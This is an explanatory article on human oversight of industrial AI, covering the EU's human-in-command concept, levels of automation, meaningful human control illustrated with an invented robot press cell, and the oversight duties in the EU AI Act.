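# Human-in-command oversight of industrial AI: meaningful control, task allocation and intervention

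## What human-in-command means in the EU Guidelines

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of its use. Human-in-command is the broadest form of oversight in European policy. People oversee the system's whole activity and its effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it. The term became established through the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a voluntary code that an independent group of experts wrote for the Commission, the EU's executive.

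The experts had every use of AI in mind, from medicine to lending. Industrial AI is the AI that firms use to make goods and run plants. In robotics, a camera and a vision model let a robot arm pick loose castings out of a bin even though no two lie the same way. Inspection systems compare pictures of car doors with examples of good and scratched paint, and flag the suspect doors. Process control means continuously adjusting a running plant, for instance with software that moves the valves of a distillation column to keep the product pure. Scheduling software sets the order in which jobs pass through a workshop and changes it when a machine breaks down. Depending on the system, the person who might want to step in is next to the arm, at the end of the line, in a control room, or at a bench waiting for the next job.

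### From a 2017 opinion to the Guidelines

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) is an advisory body through which employers, trade unions and other civil-society groups comment on EU policy. In September 2016 it decided, on its own initiative, to prepare an opinion on how AI would affect production, consumption, employment and society. It adopted the opinion, *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. The rapporteur, who steers an opinion through the Committee, was Catelijne Muller, a Dutch former lawyer from the Workers' Group.

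The Committee called for an approach in which machines remain machines and people keep control of them at all times. In the EESC's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, Muller argued that people should be "in command of if, when and how AI is used", including which tasks to hand over at all. Command in this sense starts before anyone installs a machine, whereas the Committee's wording alone could mean little more than an off switch. Some experts at the time did want a "kill switch" for AI that had escaped control.

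The Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union (2017), the German edition of the EU's official journal, uses "menschenkontrolliert" (human-controlled) for the general slogan. It keeps the English phrase "human in command" for two paragraphs about jobs and training, where the phrase refers to workers' autonomy and control. The Committee wanted workers to help develop the systems they would work with, so that the systems would be usable and the jobs would stay satisfying. It observed that algorithms were already defining and distributing work without human involvement, and it warned that workers could lose important skills. It also wanted to settle which decisions may be left to an AI system and when human intervention should be desirable or compulsory.

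So the phrase covered two claims from the start, a society's right to refuse a technology and a worker's say over the job. The first can be respected without the second, as when a country decides after full debate to allow AI scheduling in factories but the people on the shop floor have no influence over the schedule. According to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, Muller later added that people should take high-risk decisions themselves, perhaps with a machine's help, and that a machine should decide other matters only if a person could explain its reasons.

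In March 2018 three EU commissioners announced plans for an expert group on AI. EU Reporter wrote that Muller saw this as full acceptance of the requests in her opinion, which included a European ethical code. She became one of the group's 52 members. Agence Europe's *EESC calls for safeguards on AI and interaction between human beings* (2018) reported that in October 2018 the EESC urged the Commission to define the relations between people and machines in the coming guidelines, so that people would not become subordinate to machines. In *Artificial intelligence*, a separate opinion on jobs, the EESC asked for stronger application of the rules on informing and consulting workers when firms bring in AI and robots.

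The High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) published a first draft in December 2018. Its oversight requirement, headed "Governance of AI Autonomy", did not yet mention human-in-command, but it did provide that workplace users of an AI system should be free to deviate from the course the system recommends. A footnote elsewhere in the draft went further and set out a right to decide, individually and collectively, how AI systems operate at work. After receiving more than 500 comments, the group revised the text and included human-in-command in the final version of 8 April 2019. The phrase most likely came through Muller, who sat on the group, though this is an inference from the dates and the shared wording.

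### Agency, oversight and three modes

The final Guidelines start with four ethical principles, then set out seven requirements and a list of questions for checking them. "Human agency and oversight" is the first requirement. Agency means that people who use an AI system or live with its results should know enough about it to make their own informed decisions. The experts linked this to the existing right under EU data protection law not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on the person.

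The group described three modes of oversight. The European Commission repeated the definitions nearly word for word in a footnote to *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper of the same day.

- **Human-in-the-loop**: a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group added that this is often neither possible nor desirable. Software that corrects the current in a motor a thousand times a second gives nobody time to approve a correction.
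- **Human-on-the-loop**: people can intervene while the system is being designed, and they monitor it while it runs.
- **Human-in-command**: people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, societal, legal and ethical impact, and can decide when and how to use it in any particular situation. They may decide not to use it, may set how much discretion people keep during its use, or may make sure that someone can override its decisions.

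The Guidelines keep Muller's "if" as the option not to use the system, but they narrow the question from what a society wants from AI to what someone chooses "in any particular situation". The modes of oversight can also be combined, so they are not successive levels. A firm in command of its inspection software may require a person to confirm every rejected part on one line and let the software run under supervision alone on another.

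The definition's one large gap is that it does not specify whose capability counts. A plant director who can cancel the software contract satisfies it, and so does a shift team with the authority to switch the scheduler off. The 2017 opinion explicitly mentioned workers, but the Guidelines' definition uses only the word "human".

The principle of respect for human autonomy also addresses workers. Under it, the group wrote that the allocation of functions between humans and AI systems, or task allocation, should follow human-centric design principles and "leave meaningful opportunity for human choice". The group concluded that people must have oversight of work processes, and that AI should support people at work and aim to create meaningful work. Task allocation matters for industry because it largely determines what oversight can achieve. An inspector who still examines some parts by hand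 keeps the skill she needs to catch the software's mistakes, but she may lose it if her only task is to press "confirm". The group did not explain which design principles it meant or how much choice is meaningful, so an engineer could interpret its statement on task allocation in several ways.

The assessment list is more practical. For AI in work processes, its questions cover whether the organisation has considered task allocation between the system and people. Other questions cover who the "human in control" is, when and with which tools that person can intervene, and whether there is a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. Organisations tested the list between 26 June and 1 December 2019, and the European Commission dates the final version, known as ALTAI, to July 2020. Organisations use the list to assess themselves, and the Guidelines created no legal duties.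 Those came later, when the AI Act made human oversight a design requirement for high-risk systems.

Under all three modes, the oversight requirement says that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over an AI system, the more extensive testing and the stricter governance it needs. The December draft instead tied the need for testing to the system's autonomy. Suppose a plant runs the same furnace controller on two shifts, with one trained operator watching one furnace by day and one operator watching twelve by night. The final rule gives a reason for extra testing for the night shift because the operator can oversee less, whereas the draft rule does not because the controller is no more autonomous at night.

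That is a real improvement, but nobody has set how much testing a given amount of oversight can replace. A firm also has an incentive to overstate its oversight, because naming an operator in the documentation costs less than a test campaign. If that operator cannot catch the system's errors, the plant has neither effective oversight nor adequate testing.

### Do the requirements reach the factory?

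The EU Guidelines state that most of their seven requirements apply to all AI systems, but that systems which directly or indirectly affect individuals get special attention. They add that the requirements may therefore be less relevant for some applications, "for instance in industrial settings".

This is plainly right for some equipment. A model that estimates from a pump's sound when its bearing will fail uses no personal data and sorts nobody into groups, so the requirements on privacy and discrimination barely apply. Most of the examples at the start of this section are different. Scheduling software decides who does what next and how fast. A robot arm could hit the person working near it. An inspection system may overrule a worker's judgement fifty times in a shift. These systems all affect individual workers directly, so by the group's own test they deserve special attention, whatever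 the sector.

In a policy paper issued the same day, the European Commission likewise wrote that the requirements are meant for all AI systems "in different settings and industries", in proportion to their impact. It gave the example that a bad book recommendation is far less perilous than a missed cancer and may need less supervision. A robot that can crush a hand is closer in risk to the missed cancer.

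Existing safety law supports the exemption where injuries are concerned, and the Commission noted that EU safety rules already reflect several of the requirements. But safety law does much less to address the other concerns in the EESC's 2017 opinion, such as workers losing their skills or any say over their own work. After the Guidelines came out, the Committee returned to workplace issues in *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), which called for workers to be trained to stop machines in an emergency. The industrial exemption is therefore best read narrowly, as covering only equipment whose behaviour does not affect anyone's safety, tasks or prospects.

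### Other meanings of the term

Later writers have used "human-in-command" inconsistently. One industry white paper uses it for a person's involvement in every decision, which is close to what the Guidelines call human-in-the-loop. Some trade writers use it for any arrangement in which AI is only a tool and a person makes the decisions. The meanings of related terms have also shifted. The law firm Pinsent Masons keeps the Guidelines' definition of human-in-command but describes human-in-the-loop as intervention at every stage of the AI lifecycle, rather than in every decision cycle. A lifecycle has a few stages, such as design, testing and use, while a decision cycle is one pass from input to output, and an inspection camera may complete thousands of them in an hour.

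These differences affect whether real equipment counts as being under human command. For example, a furnace controller may run unattended at night within limits set by engineers, who check its log every morning and can take it out of service. Humans are in command of it under the Guidelines' definition, but not under the white paper's, because nobody takes part in the individual decisions, or under the trade writers', because the controller acts without waiting for anyone.

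EU bodies have not always used *oversight* in the broad sense either. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system's operations, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. This definition covers an operator supervising the system, but not the decision to buy the system or do without it.

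From here on, human-in-command has only the meaning given in the Guidelines, which is oversight of a system's whole activity and effects and the power to decide whether, when and how to use the system. Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle, whether or not anyone does.

### Levels of automation

Engineers had been classifying how humans and machines share decisions for four decades before the Guidelines. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978) described ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything and ignores the human. They were working on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, where the operator is far away and the signal is slow. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000) published the best-known version of the list in *A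 Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*.

On a milling machine, for example, the cutting tool wears down, and someone has to decide when to change it. Changing it too early wastes a good tool, and changing it too late ruins the part. Software that measures vibration could take over this decision to varying degrees.

| Level | What the software does | What the machinist can do |
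|---|---|---|
| 4 | Recommends a tool change on the screen | Change the tool, or carry on cutting |
| 6 | Announces a change and starts it after 30 seconds | Cancel within the 30 seconds |
| 7 | Changes the tool, then reports the change | Read the report and look into it afterwards |
| 10 | Changes the tool and reports nothing | Nothing |

At level 4 the machinist is in the loop in every sense. At level 7 she is on the loop at most, because she can monitor the changes but learns of each one only after it has been made. At level 10 she can no longer monitor them either.

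At level 6 she can stop any change, which satisfies the definition of human-in-the-loop, but she may not have time to do it. Suppose she looks after eight machines and each announces a tool change every twenty minutes. She then gets an announcement every two and a half minutes on average, and each time has half a minute to get to the screen, judge the wear and cancel. If she is clearing chips from another machine when the countdown starts, that change is effectively made at level 7.

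Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also showed why a single level of automation seldom describes a whole machine. They divided the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In the milling example, the sensor may collect vibration data with no human help and the software may estimate the tool's remaining life, while the machinist decides whether to change the tool and a mechanical arm swaps it. They proposed that designers choose the levels by looking first at the effects on the person: workload, awareness of what is going on, complacency and loss of skill. Designers would then consider how reliable the automation is and the consequences of a wrong action. Because those consequences differ, the same machine may need different levels for an 80-cent bracket and a turbine blade.

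The scale describes how a person and a computer share a decision once somebody has set the level, while human-in-command concerns setting it. A production manager might choose level 4 for turbine blades and level 7 for brackets, and switch the software off for a new alloy because nobody has tested it on that material. Those choices are what the Guidelines mean by establishing levels of human discretion and deciding not to use a system in a particular situation. The manager is still the human in command even if the machinist thinks level 7 is wrong for the brackets and cannot change it.

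## Meaningful human control applied to a robot cell

Meaningful human control is stricter than human-in-command, as the Guidelines define it. A production manager can hold every power in that definition and still not know what her machines are doing. A system is under meaningful human control when it responds to human reasons and someone can trace its behaviour to a person who understands it.

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) credits it to Article 36, a British campaign group that from 2013 argued for a legal duty to keep each attack under meaningful control. The word "meaningful" mattered because a soldier who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts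 him, without understanding the situation, has very little control. Governments did not agree on what the phrase meant, but they accepted it more readily than an outright ban, partly because it allowed weapons some autonomous functions and did not require diplomats to define autonomy.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) aims to provide a theory that engineers could design for. The theory is meant to apply outside the military too, wherever a machine puts someone's life or health at risk. The paper's civilian example is the self-driving car, but a factory robot also fits this description.

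### The night-shift cell

In an invented example, a robot cell bends brackets for car seats. The brackets come in ordinary and hardened steel, which look almost alike. A camera and a learned recognition model identify each bracket's steel, and the robot places the bracket in a press, which applies a higher force to hardened steel. An ordinary bracket that gets the higher force can develop a crack too fine to see and fail in a collision.

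Three people have some control over the cell. The night-shift operator can stop it with a button, but all she sees of its state is a green lamp, which means only that no motor or sensor has failed. An engineer at the integrator, the company that assembled the robot, camera and press into a working cell, trained the model and knows its weaknesses. He works days, and nobody can reach him at night. The production manager sets the speed. To catch up on a late order, she has raised it from eight brackets a minute to twelve, unaware that at that speed the camera has no time to take the second picture the engineer had planned for doubtful parts.

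In nearly all the training pictures, hardened brackets were in blue bins and ordinary ones in grey bins, so the model learned to tell them apart by bin colour. The engineer noticed this and put a warning deep in the manual, assuming the factory would keep each type in its own colour of bin. One night the store runs out of grey bins and sends ordinary brackets in blue ones, and the lamp stays green while the press cracks one bracket after another.

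### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998). Fischer and Ravizza held that people can be responsible for their actions even if everything they do has a prior cause, provided they have "guidance control". This requires that the process leading to the action respond to reasons and be the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see an injured stranger in the street and know that he ought to help, but be unable to leave the house. His decisions do not respond to a reason that he himself accepts. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

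Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this process beyond the brain. When people act through a machine, the machine is part of how they decide and act, so the two requirements apply to people and machine together. The requirement to respond to reasons became the tracking condition, under which a system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances.

They made "respond" precise with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. The same test applies to a classifier. One well-known image model told wolves from huskies almost perfectly by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. The press cell has the same defect. The model would label an ordinary bracket hardened if it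 lay in a blue bin, because the label depends on the bin rather than the steel. An acceptance test with ten thousand brackets in their usual bins would give an excellent score without revealing this defect.

The second half of tracking concerns aims. A system meets it if it would have behaved differently had the people's reasons been different. By that test, the cell tracks the output target very well, since it speeds up whenever the manager raises the target. It does not track the reason everyone in the plant would put first, which is not to ship a seat bracket that breaks, because nothing in the cell changes when that reason applies.

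Both halves need repair. The engineer can retrain and test the model with the bins swapped. He can also add an eddy-current sensor, which distinguishes steels by their electromagnetic response, and program the robot to set a bracket aside when the sensor and camera give different results. A cheaper repair, which leaves the model unchanged, could be to deliver only one kind of steel at night. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven pointed out that designers can change the surroundings so that the hard case never arises, for instance by giving automated cars their own lanes.

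A learned model will still make some mistakes, which the theory allows. It requires a reasonable threshold of reliability for the purpose but gives no method for setting that threshold, so someone at the plant has to decide how many cracked brackets in a million are too many.

### Tracing

The second condition adapts Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process be the person's own. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Philosophers say that his responsibility traces back to that earlier choice. With machines, responsibility may trace back to a different person. Tracing therefore requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand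 that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects.

The press cell fails the test because nobody meets both requirements at once, although someone meets each. The engineer knows about the bins but considers running the cell the factory's responsibility. The manager knows that she is responsible for the brackets but believes that the recognition works at any speed. The operator has only the lamp to go by. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described the same gap in an army whose programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overrate the weapon.

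The engineer could close the gap by having the manager run the cell with swapped bins and at different speeds during the handover, so that she sees it fail. She would then have both the knowledge and the responsibility. A signature on a form would not be enough, because she would be accepting responsibility for something she still misunderstands. This kind of remedy is supported by the theory, whose proposals include training as well as new liability rules.

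Tracing also affects what we can fairly expect of the operator. Van den Hoven argued earlier that a pilot has a duty to check before take-off whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. The operator has a similar duty at the start of her shift. But the cell gives her only a lamp to check, so the failure traces back to its designers.

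### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned the two conditions into four properties that a design team can work on.

The system should have an explicit moral operational design domain. Car engineers use "operational design domain" for the roads, weather and traffic in which an automated car can drive. The moral version adds the situations in which the system ought to operate, given the values at stake. People and machine should also have workable, compatible representations of the task, of each other's limits and of who is doing what. Each person should have enough authority to meet their responsibilities and enough ability to exercise that authority. Finally, the machine's actions should be explicitly linked to human decisions. Anyone making a decision with moral consequences should be aware of that responsibility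 at the time, and it should be easy to find out afterwards which decisions led to a given outcome.

| Property | What is wrong in the press cell | Design change |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | No rule excludes swapped bins or high speeds, and the cell runs under both | Engineer, manager and operators agree the permitted bins, steels and speeds, and the controller blocks a start outside them |
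| Compatible representations | The operator takes the green lamp to mean "parts correct", when it means "no hardware fault" | A screen shows the steel recognised, the force applied and any doubt about the part |
| Ability, authority and responsibility | The operator may stop the cell but cannot tell when she should; the manager may raise the speed but cannot judge the effect | The operator gets alarms and the right to slow the cell; a speed increase needs a trial run first |
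| Links to human decisions | The log counts brackets but does not record who changed the speed | The speed setting shows its effect on recognition before the manager confirms it, and the log stores her name and reason |

The first change does the most to prevent cracked brackets because it works even when nobody is watching. The last change would prevent few of the cracks that night, but without it the plant might spend weeks blaming the steel supplier.

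Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed the properties through structured brainstorming across several disciplines and illustrated them with automated cars and AI-based hiring, but did not test them on working systems. They consider each property necessary but do not consider the four together sufficient, and they leave open how much of each is enough. Applying the properties to a factory extends them beyond these examples. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews work on defence, driving and healthcare, and leaves out manufacturing because research on the concept was more advanced in those three fields. In automated driving, Calvert and colleagues have scored how much meaningful control each person involved can exert.

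### Can the operator do her job?

Another line of research starts with the person assigned to oversee the system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the purpose of oversight and names four conditions an overseer must meet to achieve it.

Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference. The operator appears to have it, since her button stops the robot. But the button would be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option if it were broken, or if the day shift routinely restarted the cell and shipped the brackets anyway. Her power is also incomplete, because stopping the press does nothing about the cracked brackets already in the tray. She needs a way to quarantine the whole batch.

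Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and choose a remedy. She lacks this, and a screen alone would not provide it, because at twelve brackets a minute she would have 720 labels an hour to check, one every five seconds. Sterz and colleagues suggest selecting which outputs a person has to review. If the sensor and camera disagree on one bracket in 200, the robot would set aside about four an hour, and she could examine each properly.

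Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. On this account, an operator who hits the stop button by reflex to save a colleague still has self-control, but one who is too tired to notice anything does not, nor does one whose job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Fatigue and boredom are both likely when an operator is watching a green lamp at four in the morning. Shorter spells at the cell, alternating with other work, would help more than an instruction to concentrate.

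An operator has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests. Suppose the operator earns a bonus for output and must write a report after every stop. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who expect to justify an intervention may not intervene, though accountability can also make them more attentive. The plant could remove the output bonus for this job and require a report only when someone ships a batch after an alarm.

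Sterz and colleagues say the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility. The operator lacked the knowledge, so she was not morally responsible for the cracked brackets, although a firm may still blame her. Their list of what helps and hinders an overseer draws on psychology, but they say that linking each factor to the four conditions still needs considerable empirical work.

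*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, for researchers from psychology, law, philosophy and computing. The framework breaks the overseer's task down further. To monitor well, people need the right information, and they have to notice it and interpret it correctly. An operator might overlook a confidence figure on her screen, or see "0.71" and not know whether that is bad. To intervene, she must be able to act, and the intervention must be feasible, which it may not be if every stop loses the plant an hour's production.

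Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers. Someone watches individual outputs in real time, others look at patterns over days or weeks and can retrain or redesign the system, and compliance staff enforce rules and contracts. A person in one layer can pass a problem to another, which the operator cannot do at night. If an engineer were on call, she could send him a doubtful batch, and he could take the model out of use until he had examined it. The researchers tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each rely on the other.

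### Where the accounts differ

Sterz and colleagues treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms, but their account and the Delft theory can lead to opposite conclusions about the same cell. Suppose the manager knows all about the bins and runs the brackets anyway, to avoid a penalty for late delivery. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war has meaningful control of it, because it does what she wants and she is culpable. By the same reasoning, the manager has meaningful control of the cell. Under Sterz and colleagues' account, the manager fails as an overseer because her intentions do not fit the role. Gaube and colleagues, who measure effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, would also find the oversight ineffective.

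Conversely, a cell could satisfy the Delft conditions of tracking and tracing without an overseer, for example if a mechanical gauge kept ordinary brackets out of the high-force press on an unstaffed night shift. Sterz and colleagues' conditions of effective oversight would then have no one to apply to. A plant therefore needs both tests. It can use the Delft conditions to identify a badly designed cell even when the operator is diligent, and the conditions of effective oversight to check whether an operator can do what the safety plan requires of her.

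### When manager and operator disagree

The press jams more often at twelve brackets a minute than at eight, and the operator has to open the gate and pull out sharp-edged steel in a hurry. She wants the speed returned to eight, but the manager wants to keep it at twelve. The cell responds to the manager's reasons but not to the operator's, so whether it meets the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count.

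Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately left open whose reasons count. The reasons must be human and relevant, but they may belong to a designer, a legislator or a user. Deciding which are relevant takes a moral judgement that the definition does not include. A firm could simply declare that the manager's reasons are the relevant ones.

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later sorted reasons by their distance from the action. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain the distinction with a self-driving car. Proximal reasons concern the next move, such as braking for a pedestrian. Distal reasons are the plans and values behind the trip, such as getting home safely rather than quickly. A car can respond perfectly to every proximal reason and still defeat the plan behind the trip. On the scale Calvert describes, a driver's reasons are near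 the proximal end and society's values are near the distal end.

In the press cell, "run at twelve" is a proximal reason. The manager's distal reasons are presumably to deliver on time, ship sound brackets and injure nobody, and the operator shares at least the last two. If the manager has misjudged how twelve a minute affects the jams and the recognition, running the cell at that rate follows her instruction but works against her own aims, and the distinction explains why she should slow it down. If she understands the effect and accepts the injuries, the distinction does not settle whether the cell should slow down, because a reason does not outrank another by being further from the action.

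The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argued that a system should track the reasons that actually count for or against an action, regardless of what motivates the person in charge. For example, a manager's bonus does not justify a crushed finger, even if it motivates the manager. He also noticed a drawback of his proposal. If a reason such as "prevent injuries" applies equally to everyone, a machine that tracks it is not tracking any particular person's reasons, and the theory can no longer be used to identify who is in control.

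Baum and colleagues reply that people acquire reasons through their roles. A professor's duty as a supervisor gives her a reason to make time for her students, whether or not she feels like it. A production manager likewise has a duty to protect the people working in her cell. The case for eight brackets a minute is then her own reason, even though the operator raises it.

This works well for injuries, where the manager's duty is clear, but less well when the operator wants a slower cell for more varied work and the manager wants a faster one because the plant is losing money. Both have legitimate claims, and nobody's role settles which should prevail. Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person who delegates to a machine. They leave out shared oversight and delegation by an institution, and most factories have both. A firm can use the theory to see that it is ignoring somebody's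 reasons, but who has the final say over the speed is a matter for law and negotiation.

### Can an absent engineer be in control?

Read literally, the tracing condition requires only one suitable person anywhere in the design or use of the system. If the engineer accepted responsibility for the press cell, he would seem to satisfy the condition even when he was at home and unaware of what the cell was doing.

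In the weapons debate, some scholars had insisted that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thought it was enough for commanders to follow NATO's targeting procedures before releasing the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that a person can have control without being close to the attack in space or time, but they doubted that existing procedures would give commanders the understanding they need. They added that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, so its purpose goes beyond finding a culprit. The engineer cannot prevent anything during the night, so he meets this requirement only if he could do enough beforehand.

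Baum and colleagues describe what "enough beforehand" might involve for AI agents that carry out long series of actions on their own. In their example, an agent manages a professor's correspondence and declines meetings for her. Each refusal is reasonable, but after a week most of them turn out to have gone to students who needed supervision. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and a later review comes too late for the students. The professor therefore has to set the agent's purposes, limits and priorities in advance, and specify when it must hand a matter back to her. She then inspects the results and revises her instructions.

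A press cell is much simpler than such an agent, but it also acts too often for anyone to approve each step. Suppose the engineer and the manager agree before the shift that the robot will set aside every bracket for which the sensor and camera give different results. After eight such brackets in an hour the cell slows down, and after fifteen it stops and phones the engineer on call. Each morning the engineer reads the log and adjusts the limits. On the night of the wrong bins, the first fifteen brackets would have stopped the cell in little more than a minute. The engineer would have exercised real control from home, and the operator would not have had to detect an invisible crack.

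All this depends on somebody answering the phone. Baum and colleagues accept that people should put off using a system they cannot oversee properly. Here, that means leaving the cell off at night until the plant has an engineer on call, and that decision belongs to whoever is in command.

Baum and colleagues hold that if a bracket cracks despite sensible precautions, the person who set the limits still owes those affected an explanation, because she had the chance to guard against that kind of harm. She may not deserve any blame. Several people can each owe a full explanation, so the manager cannot meet her duty by pointing to the engineer.

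They also concede that written limits and inspection records can create an illusion of control if staff complete the forms without looking at the brackets. A plant can test for this by putting a few scrap brackets in the wrong bin one night, without warning, and checking whether the cell stops and the engineer answers the phone.

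## EU law on AI in machines and at work

Whether a factory must give its press operator the knowledge and authority to intervene depends largely on two EU laws. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It has been in force since 1 August 2024 and is taking effect in stages. The Machinery Regulation sets the safety requirements machines must meet before firms may sell them in the EU. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027.

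Most duties in the AI Act concern high-risk systems. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a lift or a machine, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product provides for assessment by an outside body. Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes several ways of managing workers. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the press cell, the integrator would be the provider and the factory the deployer.

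### Article 14 clause by clause

Article 14 deals with human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026. The press cell is assumed for now to be high-risk.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Neither a design review before delivery nor a yearly audit meets this requirement. An operator who sees only a green lamp cannot oversee the system effectively.

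Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This includes risks from foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so an integrator that can foresee mixed-up bins has to allow for them. Human-in-command has a broader purpose, which extends to a system's economic and social effects. If a worker loses her skills because the software makes every judgement, that is a harm under the Guidelines, but Article 14 covers it only if it also affects her health, safety or fundamental rights.

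Article 14(3) ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The Guidelines required more testing where people could oversee less, whereas Article 14 requires more oversight where the risk is greater and leaves testing to other articles. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, an integrator could fit a sensor that stops the press, or write in the instructions that someone must check every fiftieth bracket. The instruction is cheaper for the integrator but works only if the factory follows it.

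Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What it could mean at the press cell |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The operator knows about the bin colours and sees which steel the model has recognised |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Her training includes brackets that the model got wrong with high confidence |
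| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a confidence of 0.71 is good or bad |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can sort a doubtful batch by hand or correct a label |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The stop leaves the press open and the robot holding its bracket |

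Paragraph 5 requires two people to confirm each identification made by a remote biometric system, which rarely matters on a production line.

Clause (d) brings human-in-command into the law. It repeats the Guidelines' phrase "in any particular situation" and covers two of the powers in their definition, the power not to use the system and the power to override it. The Guidelines did not specify which "human" should hold these powers, but clause (d) gives them to the people assigned to oversight. A plant director's power to cancel the software contract therefore does not satisfy clause (d) if the operator on shift cannot set the system aside.

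However, the clause governs how the provider delivers the system, so it guarantees that a manual mode exists but not that the manager will let anyone use it. It also assumes that the firm has already decided to install the system. Nothing in Article 14 obliges a firm to ask whether it should use AI for the job at all, which was the "if" in Catelijne Muller's original formula. The Act settles that question only for the practices it bans outright, including AI that infers workers' emotions, which employers have not been allowed to use since 2 February 2025 except for medical or safety reasons.

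### What Article 26 requires of employers

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties in full. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Clause (d) does not include these requirements. If the integrator has built a manual mode and the operator is the designated overseer, the factory must give her the authority to use it.

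Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective overseer. Article 26 covers causal power through "authority" and much of epistemic access through "competence" and "training", but it does not mention an overseer's motives or alertness. For example, a factory could train an operator well and give her full authority to stop the press, but also pay her a bonus for never stopping it.

Article 26 also turns the power to suspend use into a duty if the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used according to the instructions. The deployer must then inform the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority without undue delay. The press cell's manager therefore could not keep using the system while she waited for the engineer to retrain the model.

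The article leaves the firm free to organise its own resources for oversight and sets no limit on how many machines one person may watch. A plant with one operator for twelve furnaces therefore complies if it can argue that she has the necessary support, a claim that is hard to disprove before something goes wrong.

Before an employer uses a high-risk system at the workplace, it must tell the affected workers and their representatives that they will be subject to it. This article does not require the employer to ask their opinion or obtain their consent. Under Recital 92 of the AI Act, employers' other duties to inform and consult workers still apply, including those in Directive 2002/14/EC, which requires larger firms to consult on decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. The EESC asked for stronger application of these rules in 2018, but the AI Act left them unchanged.

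### Machinery leaves the AI Act's main rules

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to high-risk AI in machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The change concerns Annex I of the AI Act, which lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A. For products under Section B, which already included cars and aircraft, they apply only once lawmakers have written them into the law for that product. The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The stated reasons were the possible overlap between the AI Act and machinery law and the specific nature of the machinery sector.

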